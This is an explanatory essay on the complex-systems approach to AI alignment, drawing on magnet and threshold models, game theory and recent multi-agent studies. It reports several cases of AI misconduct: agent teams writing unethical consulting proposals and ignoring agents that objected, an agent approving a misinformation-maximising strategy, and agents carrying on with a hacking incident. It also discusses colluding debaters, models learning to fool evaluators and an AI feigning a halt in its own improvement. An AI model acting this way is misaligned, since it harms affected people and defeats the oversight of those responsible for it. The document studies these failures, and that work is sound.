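# The complex-systems approach to AI alignment

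## What is a complex system, and what could it mean to align one?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Most work on it concerns one system at a time. The complex-systems approach concerns whether many AI systems, together with the people and institutions they interact with, behave as a whole in the way people want. Its tools come from statistical physics, network science and the study of collective behaviour, fields that developed through the study of magnets, markets and crowds. In *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues (2024) applied the same ideas to AI governance.

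The AI systems discussed here are mostly language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to act or answer repeatedly, often with instructions, tools or messages from others. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests and edits again. Developers train such models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) points out that they check this training on a single agent dealing with a single user. Yet companies increasingly run agents in groups. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) mentions research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service. In such a group, one agent may plan the work while another carries it out and a third reviews it, so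 much of what each agent reads comes from other agents.

A complex system is a system of many interacting parts whose overall behaviour nobody can work out by studying the parts one at a time. Emergence occurs when these interactions produce a pattern in the whole that no part has or aims at. Researchers disagree about how to define the word. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, defines it by novelty, so that an emergent property is one that the whole has and the parts lack. The shininess of gold and the wetness of water are emergent, because a single gold atom is not shiny and a single water molecule is not wet. Mass is not emergent, because the mass of the whole is just the sum of the masses of the parts. With enough parts, differences of quantity can become differences of kind, as the physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different*.

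Someone who knows the parts of a complex system and how they interact can sometimes calculate the behaviour of the whole exactly, but not by examining the parts separately and adding up the results.

### The magnet

Each atom in a piece of iron is a tiny magnet. The Ising model, which physicists have studied for about a century, represents these atoms as a grid of arrows that can point only up or down. Each arrow tends to line up with its neighbours, but heat flips arrows at random. When the grid is hot, about half the arrows point each way, their effects cancel, and the iron is not magnetic. Below a critical temperature, most of the arrows settle in the same direction. The grid as a whole then has a direction, even though the rules don't favour up or down and each arrow interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Physicists use the term phase transition for this kind of change, in which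 a system moves from one kind of state to another at a critical value of some condition.

The arrows line up through feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Each arrow that turns up pushes its neighbours upward, and once they have turned, they help hold it there. McKenzie recounts that many scientists doubted such short-range pulls could produce order across a whole grid until Lars Onsager published an exact solution in 1944. The layout also matters, because arrows in a single line, with the same pull between neighbours, never settle into a common direction above absolute zero. This difference between the line and the grid could not be predicted from a complete description of one arrow.

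In a cold grid, nearly all the arrows can keep pointing up for a very long time even when a weak outside magnetic field favours the all-down state, because if a single arrow turns down, its neighbours soon turn it back. A state that lasts although the system's own bias favours another is called metastable. As the field gradually strengthens, little changes until it reaches a tipping point, where the arrows turn down together. Removing the field does not turn them back up. That takes a strong enough field in the opposite direction. Physicists call this dependence of the present state on the past hysteresis.

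The arrows can also represent people. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, applies a version of the model to people choosing between two options under social pressure, such as whether to trust a bank or adopt a new heating system. The outside field represents a public incentive, and heat represents the randomness in people's choices. When imitation is weak, the average choice changes smoothly with the incentive, though imitation amplifies the change. When imitation passes a certain strength, the average choice jumps even if the incentive changes gradually. Trust that has collapsed this way returns only after the incentive has risen well past the point at which trust collapsed. If every member responds to the average of the whole group, the expected wait for a shift to the favoured option grows exponentially with the number of members, so a large group will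 in practice never shift unaided.

For some physical systems, physicists can explain rigorously why a crude model works: near the critical point, most details of the material stop mattering. There is no such guarantee for crowds, so researchers have to test the resemblance case by case. *Theory of collective opinion shifts* tested it on the way applause dies away, among other things, and found both gradual and abrupt endings, as the magnet model predicts. The size of the group also matters, because a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a small one, the change is blurred, and chance alone can occasionally carry the whole group from one state to the other. Experiments with a few dozen AI agents are easily small enough for both effects to occur.

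### Granovetter's crowd

Unlike the magnet's arrows, people differ from one another, and a famous example from sociology shows that these differences can greatly affect what a group does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone and breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

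Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it stops the riot. The instigator breaks the window as before, and nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

The outcome depends on whose threshold changes. If the person with a threshold of 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the riot would stop at 50 people. At each step, the share of the crowd that riots equals the share whose thresholds were met at the previous step, and the process stops when the two shares are equal. Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the curve widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, even though the average threshold is still 25.

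Nearly identical individuals can therefore produce very different group outcomes. Granovetter pointed out that observers would wrongly see the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker. For alignment, the reverse inference, from individuals to the group, matters more. A tester who interviewed all 200 people one by one would find the two crowds practically the same, and would have no reason to expect a riot from one and a broken window from the other without also working out how the thresholds interact.

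The example overstates how fragile groups are because it assumes that people always follow their thresholds, so someone with threshold 2 will never join a lone rioter. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let individuals occasionally deviate from their thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3 percent at one setting, and most of the unpredictability disappeared. A little randomness lets somebody join early, which can close the gap where the riot had stalled. This is relevant to AI agents because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

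But Macy and Evtushenko keep the central claim that a group can get stuck in an outcome that the sum of its members' preferences would not predict. In their more extreme case, all 100 people have a threshold of 1, so everyone is eager to act but no one does, because no one is willing to go first. They also note that the 1978 article contained no empirical test. It shows what can happen in a group, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens among people or machines.

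### What "aligned" can mean for a group

A single agent is usually considered aligned if it does what its developer or user intends. A group of agents may have no single party whose intentions count in this way. Suppose ten shops each run an agent that sets prices, and each agent does exactly what its owner wants. If prices drift upward together, the owners are content and the customers are worse off. If the agents undercut one another until several shops close, the customers gain for a while and the owners lose. We can't say whether the ten agents are aligned as a group until we specify whom they should be aligned with. An alignment interface is the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a shop and its customers, and a market like this one has many such interfaces.

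Recent studies share a vocabulary but judge alignment against different standards. *Aligning AI Teams* compares a team with the same model working alone and looks for ways to restore the lone agent's behaviour. This is a sensible test when one company runs the team for one purpose and the lone agent behaves well. It is of little use for the ten shops, where no lone agent does the equivalent job. *AI Organizations* gives groups 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with safety guidelines, which makes the guidelines part of the standard. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses the group's own tendency as the standard. The experiment starts a population of identical agents evenly split between two opinions to see which one wins, then starts the population with a majority for the other opinion. If that majority holds, the paper calls the result collective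 misalignment.

The last of these yardsticks is easy to measure and needs no agreement about ethics, but it doesn't measure whether the group's behaviour is good. Agents that lean towards a bad opinion would count as collectively misaligned if an initial majority kept them on a good one. Readers who see "misalignment" in a study's title should therefore check what the group departed from before worrying about it.

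The alignment of a group may depend on more than the alignment of its members, in which case testing each agent is not enough. Granovetter's crowds are evidence for this, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that alignment "does not compose". It argues that if a model's alignment is to justify releasing it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems, and that if groups need a separate standard, aligning each model has not guaranteed an aligned group. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports biases in groups whose members show none when tested alone.

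A defender of the simple answer can reasonably reply that a properly aligned agent would attend to what the group is doing and act to prevent harm, so a group that goes wrong only shows that its members were not fully aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* concedes that the experiments it cites use different notions of alignment, and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. But the reply can make the simple answer true by definition. It also requires awareness and authority that an agent may lack. *Aligning AI Teams* finds that safety goals belonging to the whole system can be neglected when each agent keeps to its own job, and that the remedy is awareness of those goals and authority to pursue them. Training a model to be careful does not provide either, because whoever designs the team decides what each agent sees and what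 it may overrule.

A good part of alignment therefore lies in the interactions. Granovetter illustrates the same point about people with a small calculation. Someone who will join a riot once half the crowd is rioting stays out when 48 of 100 people are rioting. Now suppose 20 of the 100 are this person's friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double. The rioters then weigh 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins, even though neither the threshold nor the number of rioters has changed.

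People mostly care about a group's results, but a single result is weak evidence about a system with several lasting states. When Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds for rioting were spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, just over half of them produced no rioters or only one. An observer who saw only a few of these quiet crowds would call the city peaceful. To judge a group of AI agents by results alone, without examining its parts and interactions, a tester has to run it many times from different starting points and measure how often, and how badly, it ends up somewhere unwanted.

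Agreement within the group is also not a good sign in itself. A magnet with all its arrows pointing one way is highly ordered, but that order is neither good nor bad. Economists have had to draw the same distinction for markets. McKenzie cites Israel Kirzner's argument that showing that a market produces systematic patterns does not show that the patterns benefit society.

### Bad outcomes and collective goals

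A group can do harm without having a goal. In the tragedy of the commons, many people each draw on a shared resource for their own benefit until it runs out, which leaves them all worse off though none of them intended it. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation has the same structure. Residents of two colours live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even when they want only about 30 percent of their neighbours to match, they end up in separate neighbourhoods, though every resident would have been satisfied with a mixed one.

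A different case is a group that acts as one agent with a goal of its own. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a formal way to determine when a set of language-model agents, each with its own instructions and objectives, behaves as if it were a single agent with a coherent aim. One of its examples is debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides to expose flaws in each other's case. The method depends on the two systems being real opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect form one agent working towards something other than the truth, and the debate would no longer work as a safeguard.

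The distinction affects what a remedy has to do. Changing the rules of access may be enough to save a commons, because nothing in the arrangement works to defeat the new rules. Colluding debaters, however, might find a way around a new rule. Resistance alone doesn't prove that a system has a goal, since a metastable magnet has none and also returns to its old state after a small disturbance. Better evidence would come from blocking a group's usual route to an outcome and seeing whether it finds another route to the same outcome.

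## What does the complex-systems approach claim?

Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague in 2022. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and had worked on AI strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by the research programme MATS. The group's founding post, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), points out that every alignment interface has its own alignment problem. Developers have to align an AI with their intentions, governments have to align the developers, and citizens have to align the governments. Most research covers only one interface and leaves out the rest of the world.

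In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit said the group was reacting against much early work on AI safety, which assumed one person and one AI and supposed that the first really powerful AI would resolve everyone else's conflicts. He expected a messier world in which people, AI systems and institutions all keep some power. The founding post lists several related approaches, including Andrew Critch and David Krueger's "multi-multi" programme, which deals with many people and many AI systems, and Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services. The group took from Drexler the idea of an AI ecosystem in which no single agent is strong enough to take over.

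Others reached similar conclusions by looking inside a single AI. In *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, Steinhardt (2023) treats a neural network's weights and layers as the interacting parts, and expects the network to be hard to control for the same reasons that traffic and financial markets are. Steinhardt credits Dan Hendrycks, who argued for this view early on as a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab, and draws on a 2022 essay by Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside on complex systems and AI safety.

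Several claims recur in the literature, though its writers don't share a single doctrine. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

### Problems at different interfaces are strongly coupled

Researchers who work on aligning the first very powerful AI with its creators usually set politics aside because they assume the AI will later handle it well. This is harmless if the two problems barely affect each other, but the founding post puts significant probability on their interacting strongly. Suppose a company builds a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people and does exactly what its users ask. The interface between the AI and its users then works well, but elections may no longer work well.

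People can also influence AI in return. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a "performative target shift", in which people who deal with AI systems every day may change their values, and so change the standard developers use to judge the next system. For instance, widespread use might make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own.

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon described nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than those between subsystems. Waites (2026) explains in *Artificial Organisations* that such subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, but that their long-run behaviour depends on their aggregate effects on one another. Anyone who sets politics aside is assuming that the world is nearly decomposable, which may be reasonable for a one-year project and unreasonable for a thirty-year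 one. The claim of strong coupling would look weak if developers' success at aligning their models turned out to depend little on how fast their rivals moved or what governments demanded. So far, its proponents have judged the coupling to be strong from examples, without measuring it.

### Aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that an agent can match its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics, like the pricing agents of the ten shops. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, aligning the group as a group doesn't fully solve the problem, because the group then has to deal with other groups, institutions and changing incentives.

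The most direct test is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the study of business tasks mentioned earlier. In ten of its twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy writes a proposal for a client. Each task is based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one task, the client is a regional bank that wants higher profits. The lender in the real case, Countrywide Financial, had increased its profits by discriminating against borrowers. Human raters scored 74 proposals for ethics without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals by single agents averaged 0.72 and those by teams averaged 0.38. Single agents also refuse more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 4.1, the main model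 in the study.

The transcripts suggest why. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended to do it without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but other agents ignored them and then stopped writing to them, so the objections never reached the agent that wrote the final proposal.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents' behaviour evidently mattered, but a well-aligned agent would have stopped, so the incident doesn't show aligned parts forming a misaligned whole.

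Since the claim only denies a guarantee, one clear counterexample establishes it, and no number of well-behaved teams could refute it. People building such teams need to know how often aligned parts make an aligned team. Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. Neither OpenAI model was a clear success, though, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following basic instructions, such as how to format emails.

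### Unreliable parts can form a reliable whole

A system can also be reliable even if its members aren't. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) gives the example of science, in which fallible people produce reliable knowledge by criticizing and correcting one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and allows agents to have any goals, even deceptive ones, provided that an outside institution makes harmful coordination unprofitable. Safety then depends heavily on the institution, which has to detect what the agents are doing and impose penalties they can't escape.

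Waites built a small institution of this kind for writing documents. One agent drafts the text, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. When the system received an impossible assignment, it moved over five rounds from making things up to refusing and proposing alternatives, though nobody had told it to refuse. The demonstration is promising, but without a control group it doesn't show that separating the roles caused the improvement. Every agent also came from the same family of models, and the system itself drafted the paper, under Waites's direction.

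Adding a reviewer is not enough on its own. In one of Shen and colleagues' software tasks, an agent proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway. Waites's checker had a specific question and the documents needed to answer it, which may be why it caught much more.

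Steinhardt suggests diversity as another safeguard. If one model acquires a dangerous goal, other models may act to stop it, but only if they don't share the goal, and copies of the same model probably would share it. Steinhardt also notes Hendrycks's counterargument that economic and selection pressures on a varied population of AI systems may produce worse goals in the ecosystem as a whole.

### The structure of interactions can matter more than the agents

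In an interview with Filan, Kulveit explains the reasoning behind this claim. In statistical physics and network science, the interactions among many parts can matter so much that researchers can ignore most details of the parts themselves. Human institutions sometimes work this way by design. For example, knowing the rules of the court helps predict how a lawsuit will proceed, and personal details such as the judge's taste in coffee are unnecessary.

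Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested the idea with a game. Three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short of a threshold, a rule determines who is eliminated: the poorest agent, the richest, one chosen at random, one chosen by vote, or everyone at the end. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven language models in 228 settings. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

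Small changes in wording also had large effects. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the agents let the poorest member be eliminated 22 percent of the time when the rule didn't specify who would bear the loss, and 81 percent when it did, although the payoffs were identical. Over several rounds, anonymity only delayed this behavior, because the agents worked out the hidden rule from the eliminations they saw.

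But in Chen's results, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of rule. Under the same rule, the average share eliminated differed by 31 to 68 percentage points between the best and worst models, depending on the rule. Under the voting rule, it was 8 percent for GPT-4.1 nano and 76 percent for GPT-5.1. The best rule also varied by model. Six models did best when nobody was eliminated until the end, while Gemini 3 Pro did best when the richest agent bore the loss. Eliminating the poorest was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any setting.

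Shen and colleagues also provide evidence against the claim. They sampled 90 different consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the arrangement had little effect on the ethics gap, although going from one agent to a team made a large difference for Opus 4.1. These results support the claim that structure can outweigh the agents, but not a general rule that it does. Nobody has yet worked out when researchers can ignore the details of language-model agents, as physicists can with some materials.

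### Composites can acquire goals of their own

The founding post uses the word "moloch" for an emergent pattern that acquires some agency and pursues goals of its own. Steinhardt's examples include an ant colony, which finds food and defends its nest though each ant follows simple rules. Bureaucracies and companies act to preserve themselves and to grow, whatever their founders wanted, and well-meaning people often do harm as a group. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, society seemed to have the goal of keeping the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) close to 1. When cases fell, people became less careful, and cases rose again.

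The pandemic example shows how easily feedback can be mistaken for a goal. People reacted to the news, and their reactions held the reproduction number near 1, although no person or group aimed for that. Selection can create the same appearance. Organisations that made no effort to survive have mostly disappeared, so those that remain would look eager to survive even if survival was never their goal. To establish the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that treating the composite as an agent predicts its behaviour better than feedback and selection alone, for example when someone blocks its usual route to an outcome. If groups of AI agents repeatedly failed such tests, the claim would be much less interesting. The Prague group hopes for a theory of hierarchical agency describing how composite agents and their members influence each other.

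Steinhardt considers the objection that a neural network may not develop goals as a colony does, because single artificial neurons don't adapt to their surroundings the way ants, people and firms do. Steinhardt answers that adaptive parts could form at a level between single neurons and the whole network, and compares them to a compulsion in a human brain that resists treatment. This answer is speculative. The objection is weaker for groups of language-model agents, because the agents do respond to one another.

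### Fixing the parts in isolation does not reliably steer the whole

A city builds new highways to relieve congestion, but they attract enough new drivers to make it worse. A park brings in a predator to control an invasive species, but the predator eats the native ones too. Steinhardt attributes such failures to two features of complex systems. Emergence makes it hard to trace a failure to one component, and feedback lets the other components respond to every correction. Steinhardt recommends building safety into AI early, citing Hendrycks and Woodside for the principle that a large safe system often grows out of a small safe one. Training a model under careless evaluators and improving the oversight later would be risky, since the model could learn to fool those evaluators and get better at deception as the oversight improved.

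Steinhardt discloses in his post that GPT-4 produced the traffic and park examples. They illustrate the argument but can't be used to estimate how often interventions fail. A commenter on the post raised two better objections. One is that the thesis is partly circular if "complex" just means hard to understand and therefore hard to control. The other is that the examples stop after a single attempt, whereas a central bank that causes a bubble can use feedback to change course.

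Shen and colleagues avoid the circularity by changing the part and then measuring the whole. They replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 and left the teams otherwise unchanged. In the consultancy, the ethics penalty for working as a team fell from 0.48 to about 0.05. In a task about treating sepsis patients, it fell from 0.15 to less than 0.01. In a task about recommending news, the new model made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the penalty stayed at 0.14. Improving the parts nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, but a developer who tested only single agents could not have known which two.

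### Yudkowsky's objection

Repeated correction works only if people survive their mistakes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, thinks they won't survive their mistakes with advanced AI. In a comment under the founding post, he wrote that the interface between developers and a single AI is far harder and more lethal than every other interface, and different in kind. An employee who sells a lab's code to a foreign power and a government that has no idea what is going on are both real dangers, but the skills for dealing with them have nothing to do with building a very intelligent machine that doesn't kill everyone. Good governance might help a lab use a technical breakthrough, but it can't replace one. Yudkowsky suspected that people turn to the other interfaces because they look easier, and then draw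 a neat diagram to suggest a connection.

This argument and the founding post could both be right, because the argument is mainly about skills and the post is mainly about causes. Knowing how to negotiate a treaty may not help at all in aligning a neural network, but the treaty could still determine how much time the researchers get.

Kulveit addressed what seemed to be the underlying disagreement rather than answering the objection point by point. Kulveit reads Yudkowsky as dividing AI systems sharply into weak ones, which are safe but can't help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit expects mostly continuous change, with useful and only partly dangerous systems in between. The most powerful AI would then remain weaker than the rest of the world combined, so no one could settle politics by building it first, and people would have to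 align the whole ecosystem.

Kulveit developed this in a follow-up post, *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Suppose developers regularly test a model during training with tasks that tempt it to deceive them. If its abilities grow continuously, it will at some stage try to deceive them and do it badly. The developers can then stop, study it and try again. The post doesn't claim that continuity guarantees safety. Even if every system were almost perfectly aligned, people might still end up powerless, which a later section discusses as gradual disempowerment.

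Several commenters thought this missed the point. One replied that Kulveit had bundled three assumptions together: that models which behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models, that progress will be slow, and that a model can be weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to help with alignment. There is no obvious reason for all three to be true or false together. Another commenter, whose first reaction had resembled Yudkowsky's, did not think the disagreement was about continuity. *Continuity Assumptions* concedes that the assumptions can be separated in principle but says they seem strongly correlated in practice. Researchers who accept one may well tend to accept the others, but that doesn't show that the assumptions are true or false together.

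The discussion of the follow-up post produced a clearer version of the rejoinder. Smooth progress doesn't help if an AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. Speed also matters. One commenter imagined an algorithm that takes a day to reach the level of a preschooler and another day to reach superintelligence, without any sudden jump. Kulveit answered that developers with sensible oversight would notice and halt at roughly the human level. Others replied that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving, and that competition would prevent a pause anyway. The objection about competition, however, supports the claim that interfaces are coupled, because it implies that what happens between a developer and its AI depends on relations among developers.

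The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the reviewer Clara Collier, who objected that most people in the field expect future AI to be similar enough to today's that present work is useful. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defender of the gradual view suspected that the real disagreement was whether gradual progress gives humanity more than one try.

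Evidence could settle some of this. Developers can measure how much each new model contributes to alignment research and how well it deceives its overseers, which bears on whether models become useful before they become dangerous. They can also check whether a safeguard developed on one generation of models still works on the next. Historians and economists could study whether labs under heavier competition cut their safety testing, and so roughly estimate the strength of at least one coupling between interfaces.

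It is much harder to learn in advance whether lessons from weak systems will hold for a system that could overpower everyone. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can misbehave seriously and people can still investigate afterwards, as Kulveit's view requires. The incident is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he denies only that such experience will be enough when a much stronger system arrives. Kulveit also doubted that individual observations would change many minds, since clever people on either side can usually fit them into their existing views.

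## How does it differ from single-agent and game-theoretic framings?

The term "agent-based" has two nearly opposite meanings in alignment writing. One is the view that alignment is a property of a single agent, which the complex-systems approach disputes. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes a research agenda that seeks alternatives to "agent-level models of alignment". Kulveit and others work on it, with an estimated total of five to ten full-time positions. They study economic and cultural systems, institutions that rely on AI, and the separate drives within one AI.

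The other meaning of "agent-based" refers to a research method, agent-based modelling. The modeller writes rules for many simple agents, lets them interact, usually on a computer, and watches what the population does. Schelling's model of segregation is a famous example. Complex-systems researchers use the method heavily, so someone can reject agent-based alignment and still use agent-based models. *Collective cooperative intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Barfuss, Flack and colleagues on how groups learn to cooperate, repeats a familiar complaint that such models are "garbage-in-garbage-out", because they easily acquire too many adjustable parameters and the agents' rules may rest on neither theory nor data. This complaint applies only partly to experiments with language-model agents, because researchers write the agents' prompts but not the rules by which they decide.

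### One game, three framings

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It already deals with groups, so its difference from the complex-systems approach is easy to overstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines the field to include outcomes that perhaps none of the players intended, which sounds a lot like emergence.

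Suppose 50 agents each choose A or B, which could be two file formats that are more useful the more others use them. Each agent earns a payoff equal to the fraction of the other agents who made the same choice, plus a bonus of 0.1 for choosing A, which is slightly better in itself. If 60 percent of the others have chosen A, an agent earns 0.7 by choosing A and 0.4 by choosing B.

A tester using a single-agent framing examines each agent alone. With nobody to match, an agent earns 0.1 for A and nothing for B, so it picks A. All 50 agents do the same. If the developer wants A, every agent passes. The tester has correctly found that the agents lean toward A, but the test doesn't measure how an agent weighs that lean against the choices of others.

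A game theorist looks for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no agent could gain by switching alone. If all the agents choose A, each earns 1.1, and an agent that switched to B would earn nothing. If all choose B, each earns 1, and an agent that switched to A would match nobody and earn only the 0.1 bonus. Both are therefore Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, every agent chooses A with a probability of 45 percent. Either option then earns 0.55 on average, so no agent has a reason to prefer one.

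Knowing a game's equilibria isn't enough to predict what the group will do. In *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) point out that Nash equilibrium theory doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium if they don't start in one, or which one they reach if there are several.

A researcher with a dynamic framing specifies where the group starts and how its members revise their choices. Suppose the agents take turns in random order, and each picks the option that currently pays more. That option is A if more than 45 percent of the others are on A, and B if fewer are. A group that starts with 25 of its 50 agents on A therefore ends at all-A, while a group with identical agents and payoffs that starts with 20 on A ends at all-B and stays there. The researcher then asks how long each state lasts when agents sometimes make mistakes,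 and what would move the group out of it.

### From payoffs to the magnet

When agents can make mistakes, the game becomes the magnet model. Let m be the collective opinion, the share of the other agents on A minus the share on B, which runs from -1 to +1. Choosing A earns the share on A, (1 + m)/2, plus 0.1, and choosing B earns the share on B, (1 - m)/2, so A's advantage is m + 0.1.

Now suppose that agents choose the better option only more often than not, and more reliably the bigger its advantage. The usual way to express this is the logit rule, under which the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is proportional to A's advantage:

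P(A) / P(B) = e^(2β(m + 0.1))

The number β measures how sharply agents respond to the difference, and the 2 is there only to tidy the next line. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the chance of choosing A is

P = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)], with h = 0.1.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to +1. When β is 0, agents choose either option with equal probability, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better one. The same formula describes an arrow in a magnet where each arrow is influenced by the average of all the others. The bonus h corresponds to the outside field, and β is the inverse of the temperature. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports measured curves of this shape in language models, as a later section describes.

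A group of many such agents settles when the average choice m leads the agents to make the same average choice again, so that m = tanh β(m + h). With β = 1, the example has one solution, with about 81 percent of agents on A, and the group reaches it from any start. With β = 2, there are three solutions. The group settles with nearly 99 percent on A if it starts above the middle solution, at about 40 percent, and with only about 3.5 percent on A if it starts below. Making every agent better at picking the option with the higher payoff can therefore leave the group stuck on the option with the lower payoff.

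A run of mistakes will eventually free a stuck group, but it may take a very long time. A round is the time it takes for each agent to revise its choice once on average. With β = 2 and everyone starting on B, a group of 20 agents takes roughly 400 rounds on average to switch to A, and a group of 50 takes tens of thousands.

### How economists got there first

Economists worked out most of this in the 1990s, well before anyone applied it to language models. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied large populations in which each player interacts directly with only a few neighbours, but any two players affect each other through a chain of neighbours. William Brock and Steven Durlauf developed the version in which everyone responds to the population average. Durlauf (1999), in *How can statistical mechanics contribute to social science?*, applied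 this kind of model to differences between groups in school attendance, drug use and births outside marriage.

In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf explain how the models are related. If people feel no pull towards others' choices, they choose independently, and the average for a large population is just the average of its individuals, so the single-agent framing is enough. If everyone responds to the population average, the resting points are the solutions of the equation above, which Blume and Durlauf identify as the Curie-Weiss model of magnetization from physics. As β grows, the two stable resting points approach the Nash equilibria in which everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B.

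Game theorists had also developed models of noisy choice separately. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) keeps the idea of equilibrium but lets the players make errors. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses better options with higher probability and correctly anticipates the probabilities of the others' choices. For the logit rule, the condition in the example is again m = tanh β(m + h). McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from several experiments with people, so game theorists also measure responses.

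The equilibrium condition doesn't show which solutions are stable. With β = 2, the point at 40 percent on A satisfies it, as do the other two, but even the slightest disturbance will move the group away from that point. Blume and Durlauf tell stable solutions from unstable ones with an equation of motion, in which m changes at the rate tanh β(m + h) - m. They cite a standard result that a large population follows this equation closely over any fixed length of time.

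Game theorists also have several ways to choose among equilibria, and in this example all of them favour A. All-A has the higher payoff. A is also risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. McKelvey and Palfrey show that gradually removing the errors from their equilibrium picks out one Nash equilibrium in almost every game, and here it is all-A. If agents keep revising their choices and rarely make mistakes, they spend nearly all their time on A in the very long run, so all-A is what economists call stochastically stable. In games where the risk-dominant option has the lower payoff, it is still the one selected, so errors don't reliably lead a group to the best outcome. But even in this example, a group of 50 that starts with 30 percent on A will probably spend tens of thousands of rounds on B, which may be longer than a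 deployed system ever runs.

Auletta and colleagues argue that the long-run distribution is less appealing as a prediction when the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with the number of players. They propose predicting metastable distributions instead. A probability distribution over the group's possible states is metastable if a group that starts from it stays within a small distance ε of it for at least T steps. They study the magnet-like game in which everyone interacts with everyone and neither option is better, and prove that the distributions concentrated on full agreement are metastable when the noise is low enough. They also prove that a group with a large initial majority gets close to one of these distributions quickly. So a prediction also requires knowing which option the majority favored at the start.

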